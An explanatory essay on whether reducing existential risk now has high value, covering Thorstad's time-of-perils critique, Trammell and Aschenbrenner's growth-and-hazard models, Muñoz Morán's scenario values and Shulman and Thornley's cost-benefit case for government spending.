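Reducing existential risk now has high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on protection, but the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

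Natural risks become important again once technological risks are low. Ord puts all natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the lowest later risk in the table. If people removed every technological danger but never learned to survive super-eruptions, humanity could expect to last about a million years. If they dealt with eruptions too, the remaining natural risk would be closer to 1 in a million per century, and humanity could expect to last about 100 times longer. This work could wait, though, because the chance of such a catastrophe during two perilous centuries is only about 1 in 5,000.

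### Growing wisdom and existential security

The table shows what the time of perils hypothesis would imply, but gives no reason to believe it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say people have defended the hypothesis "surprisingly little, for its importance".

Sagan thought that technology had made humanity powerful before it became wise, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and thinks it may become more prudent, patient and united as it matures. Thorstad asks how much any of these virtues could reduce existential risk. A country with 5% of the world's population might care about 20 times as much about existential risk if it cared about everyone else as much as its own people. The increase would be smaller for the at least two countries that each have more than 15%. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a factor much larger than 20.

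His argument covers only how much people would care about the future. Some dangers exist because states are divided, and unity could reduce those by more than twentyfold. If the nine nuclear states had one government, the risk of a nuclear war between them would largely disappear, even if that government cared no more about the future than the nine separate governments had.

Patience is harder to increase. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies can consider longer periods than politicians facing an election. Thorstad doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are. Commissioners and assemblies may help, but nobody has shown how they would make the world hundreds of times safer within a century or two.

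In Ord's plan for existential security, people first bring the present dangers under control and then build safeguards that keep the risk low for good. He argues in *The Precipice* that the dangerous period can hardly last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either control the risks or destroy itself. He is right about the duration, since at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is only 16%. But the argument gives no reason to expect safety, because it doesn't establish which of the two outcomes is more likely.

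Settling other planets would not bring safety quickly either. It would help against impacts and eruptions, which make up a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or a pathogen that people could carry to them. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough away, but people will not reach them for many millennia. (He sets aside the possibility that an aligned superintelligence could end the perilous period.)

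### Whether wealth buys safety

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for the time of perils comes from economics. In some countries, pollution first rose with income and then fell, because richer people could afford to clean up and cared more about doing so. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow a similar curve.

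In his early model, society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumption goods and producing safety. The hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and value survival more, so the best policy shifts more and more effort into safety. The hazard rate can then fall fast enough to give society a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

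Thorstad has several objections. Pessimists mainly fear AI and engineered pathogens, and these come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, as the deflection dilemma shows for asteroids. And Aschenbrenner assumed that society would choose the best policy, although each country would rather let others pay for protection.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that it answers the first objection. In the version of December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology itself raise the hazard rate. Technology also sets the most that people could consume, A, and they choose what share of it, x, to consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is proportional to

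A^α × x^β

where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it.

The effect of wealth depends on η, which measures how quickly marginal utility rises as consumption falls (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it γ). If η = 2 and life is barely worth living at a consumption of 1, the utility of consuming C is 1 − 1/C. Utility stays below 1 however rich people become, so extra consumption soon adds very little, but they would still lose all their utility if they died. The table shows the largest share of consumption they would give up to avoid a 1% chance of immediate death, if they considered only the present period.

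| Consumption, as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living | Share they would give up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 50% |

Martin and Pindyck's model has no such effect. People facing a certain loss of 20% of their consumption would give up 20% to avoid it, whether rich or poor.

At first, people in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model are too poor to give up any consumption for safety, so the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Later they give up a growing share of what they could consume, and the hazard rate falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is greater than 1. If η is exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to one divided by time, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

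One simulation starts in 1949 and reaches the present in its 75th year, when the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. The rate keeps rising for about 25 years, to nearly 0.2%, and then declines. In the long run it falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, leaving natural risk aside.

This decline is much more gradual than the sudden drop in Thorstad's table. A thousand years after its peak, the risk would still be roughly 0.2% or 0.3% per century. But the sum of all future risks is finite because the risk keeps falling. Cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of indefinite survival by nearly one percentage point. Reducing risk now can therefore be extremely valuable even if complete safety is many centuries away.

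The result depends on β being greater than α, which means that the risk would fall if people kept their consumption constant and devoted all further growth to safety. If β is not greater than α, people cannot avoid catastrophe without reducing their consumption to zero. Thorstad's second objection is still relevant, because safety technologies that create new dangers make the assumption less likely to hold.

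Rivalry between states is a more serious problem. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised it against the early model in a comment quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion. States may pay for weapons and dangerous technologies because they fear conquest, and that fear does not disappear as they grow richer. Russia and the United States have each grown much richer since 1949, and both still keep missiles ready to launch. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from ever starting to fall.

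According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, once some dangerous technology exists, technology can lower risk by providing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk "may easily be high". In the 2024 simulation, though, a sudden ten-year advance in technology raises the chance of survival only slightly, from about 65% to 65.7%.

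Faster growth can also be disastrous if policy doesn't respond to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. The chance of surviving for ever is about 14% if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but zero if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

*On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that people should respond to danger by moving faster. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They also assume that all technologies advance together, so their results don't justify speeding up a particularly dangerous one.

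### Other possible futures

Thorstad's models allow only a few patterns of risk and value. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measures time in years instead of centuries and lets a reduction in risk last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next century and about 1% per century after that, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

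He also considers a second perilous period after the first, and a value that rises very quickly up to a limit. The table shows the value, in years of the present world, of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its size for five years.

| Course of the risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Rapid growth to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
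| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

The values run from about four hours to more than 50,000 years. A second perilous period lowers them by only about a fifth. Rapid growth makes the cut worth 180 years even if the risk never falls, because much of the benefit arrives before extinction is likely. (The calculations stop after 120,000 years, and Muñoz Morán warns that this can be misleading when the risk declines gradually.)

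How long the reduction lasts also matters. If there is one perilous period and value stays constant, a cut that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending it from 50 years to 2,000 makes it only three and a half times more valuable. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most actions would last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a little later.

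Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so we might weight each by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a perilous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expects a risk of 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.7v, 17 times as much as in the simple model. Almost all of that value comes from the unlikely case. A critic of the argument for high value therefore has to show that the time of perils is extremely improbable, not just unproven, or that people should not let small chances of huge benefits decide what they do.

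Such confidence is hard to justify either way. Pessimists already believe that the risk rose abruptly from a very low level, and it could stay high, fall again or go up and down. The low risk of the past shows only that humanity can live safely without dangerous technologies.

### The benefit to people alive today

The case for reducing these risks need not depend on the distant future. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and governments already pay to save lives. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them.

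Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They describe a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI. They expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

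The United States has about 340 million people. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, reducing its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 American lives on average, at about $1.2 million each. If it would kill five in eight, each life saved costs $1.9 million. American agencies typically value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so the programme easily passes their usual test, even though the calculation leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born. The programme would cost each American about $120 a year.

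Background risk makes little difference to this argument. A background extinction risk of 20% per century would cut less than two years, on average, from the life of someone with 40 years left. In Thorstad's simple model, the same risk limits the value of humanity's whole future to 4v.

The weakest figure is the 0.1 percentage-point reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century is about 1.8% per decade, so the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% per decade, so it would have to remove more than three-quarters of that. Catastrophes that some people survived would add to both totals. But at $10 million per life, the programme would still be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of everyone's death by only 0.012 percentage points, about a tenth of the superforecasters'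 figure per decade.

Only large, rich countries could justify such a programme alone. New Zealand has about 5.3 million people, so the same reduction would save 5,300 of its citizens on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $53 billion, far less than the programme would cost.

Present people would also pay for only a limited amount of safety. Governments would fund the cheapest measures first and stop when the next one cost more than the value of the lives it was likely to save. Shulman and Thornley argue that this policy would still lower existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future, because voters would not accept extreme sacrifices for future generations.

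Policymakers who count only present lives will see the death of 99% of humanity as almost as bad as the death of everyone, so they will have little reason to build a refuge where a few thousand survivors could start again. They will also neglect later protection, such as halving the risk in every century from the next one onwards, because it would benefit almost nobody alive today. But in Thorstad's simple model, with a risk of 20% per century, that halving would be worth four times as much as eliminating all the risk in this century.
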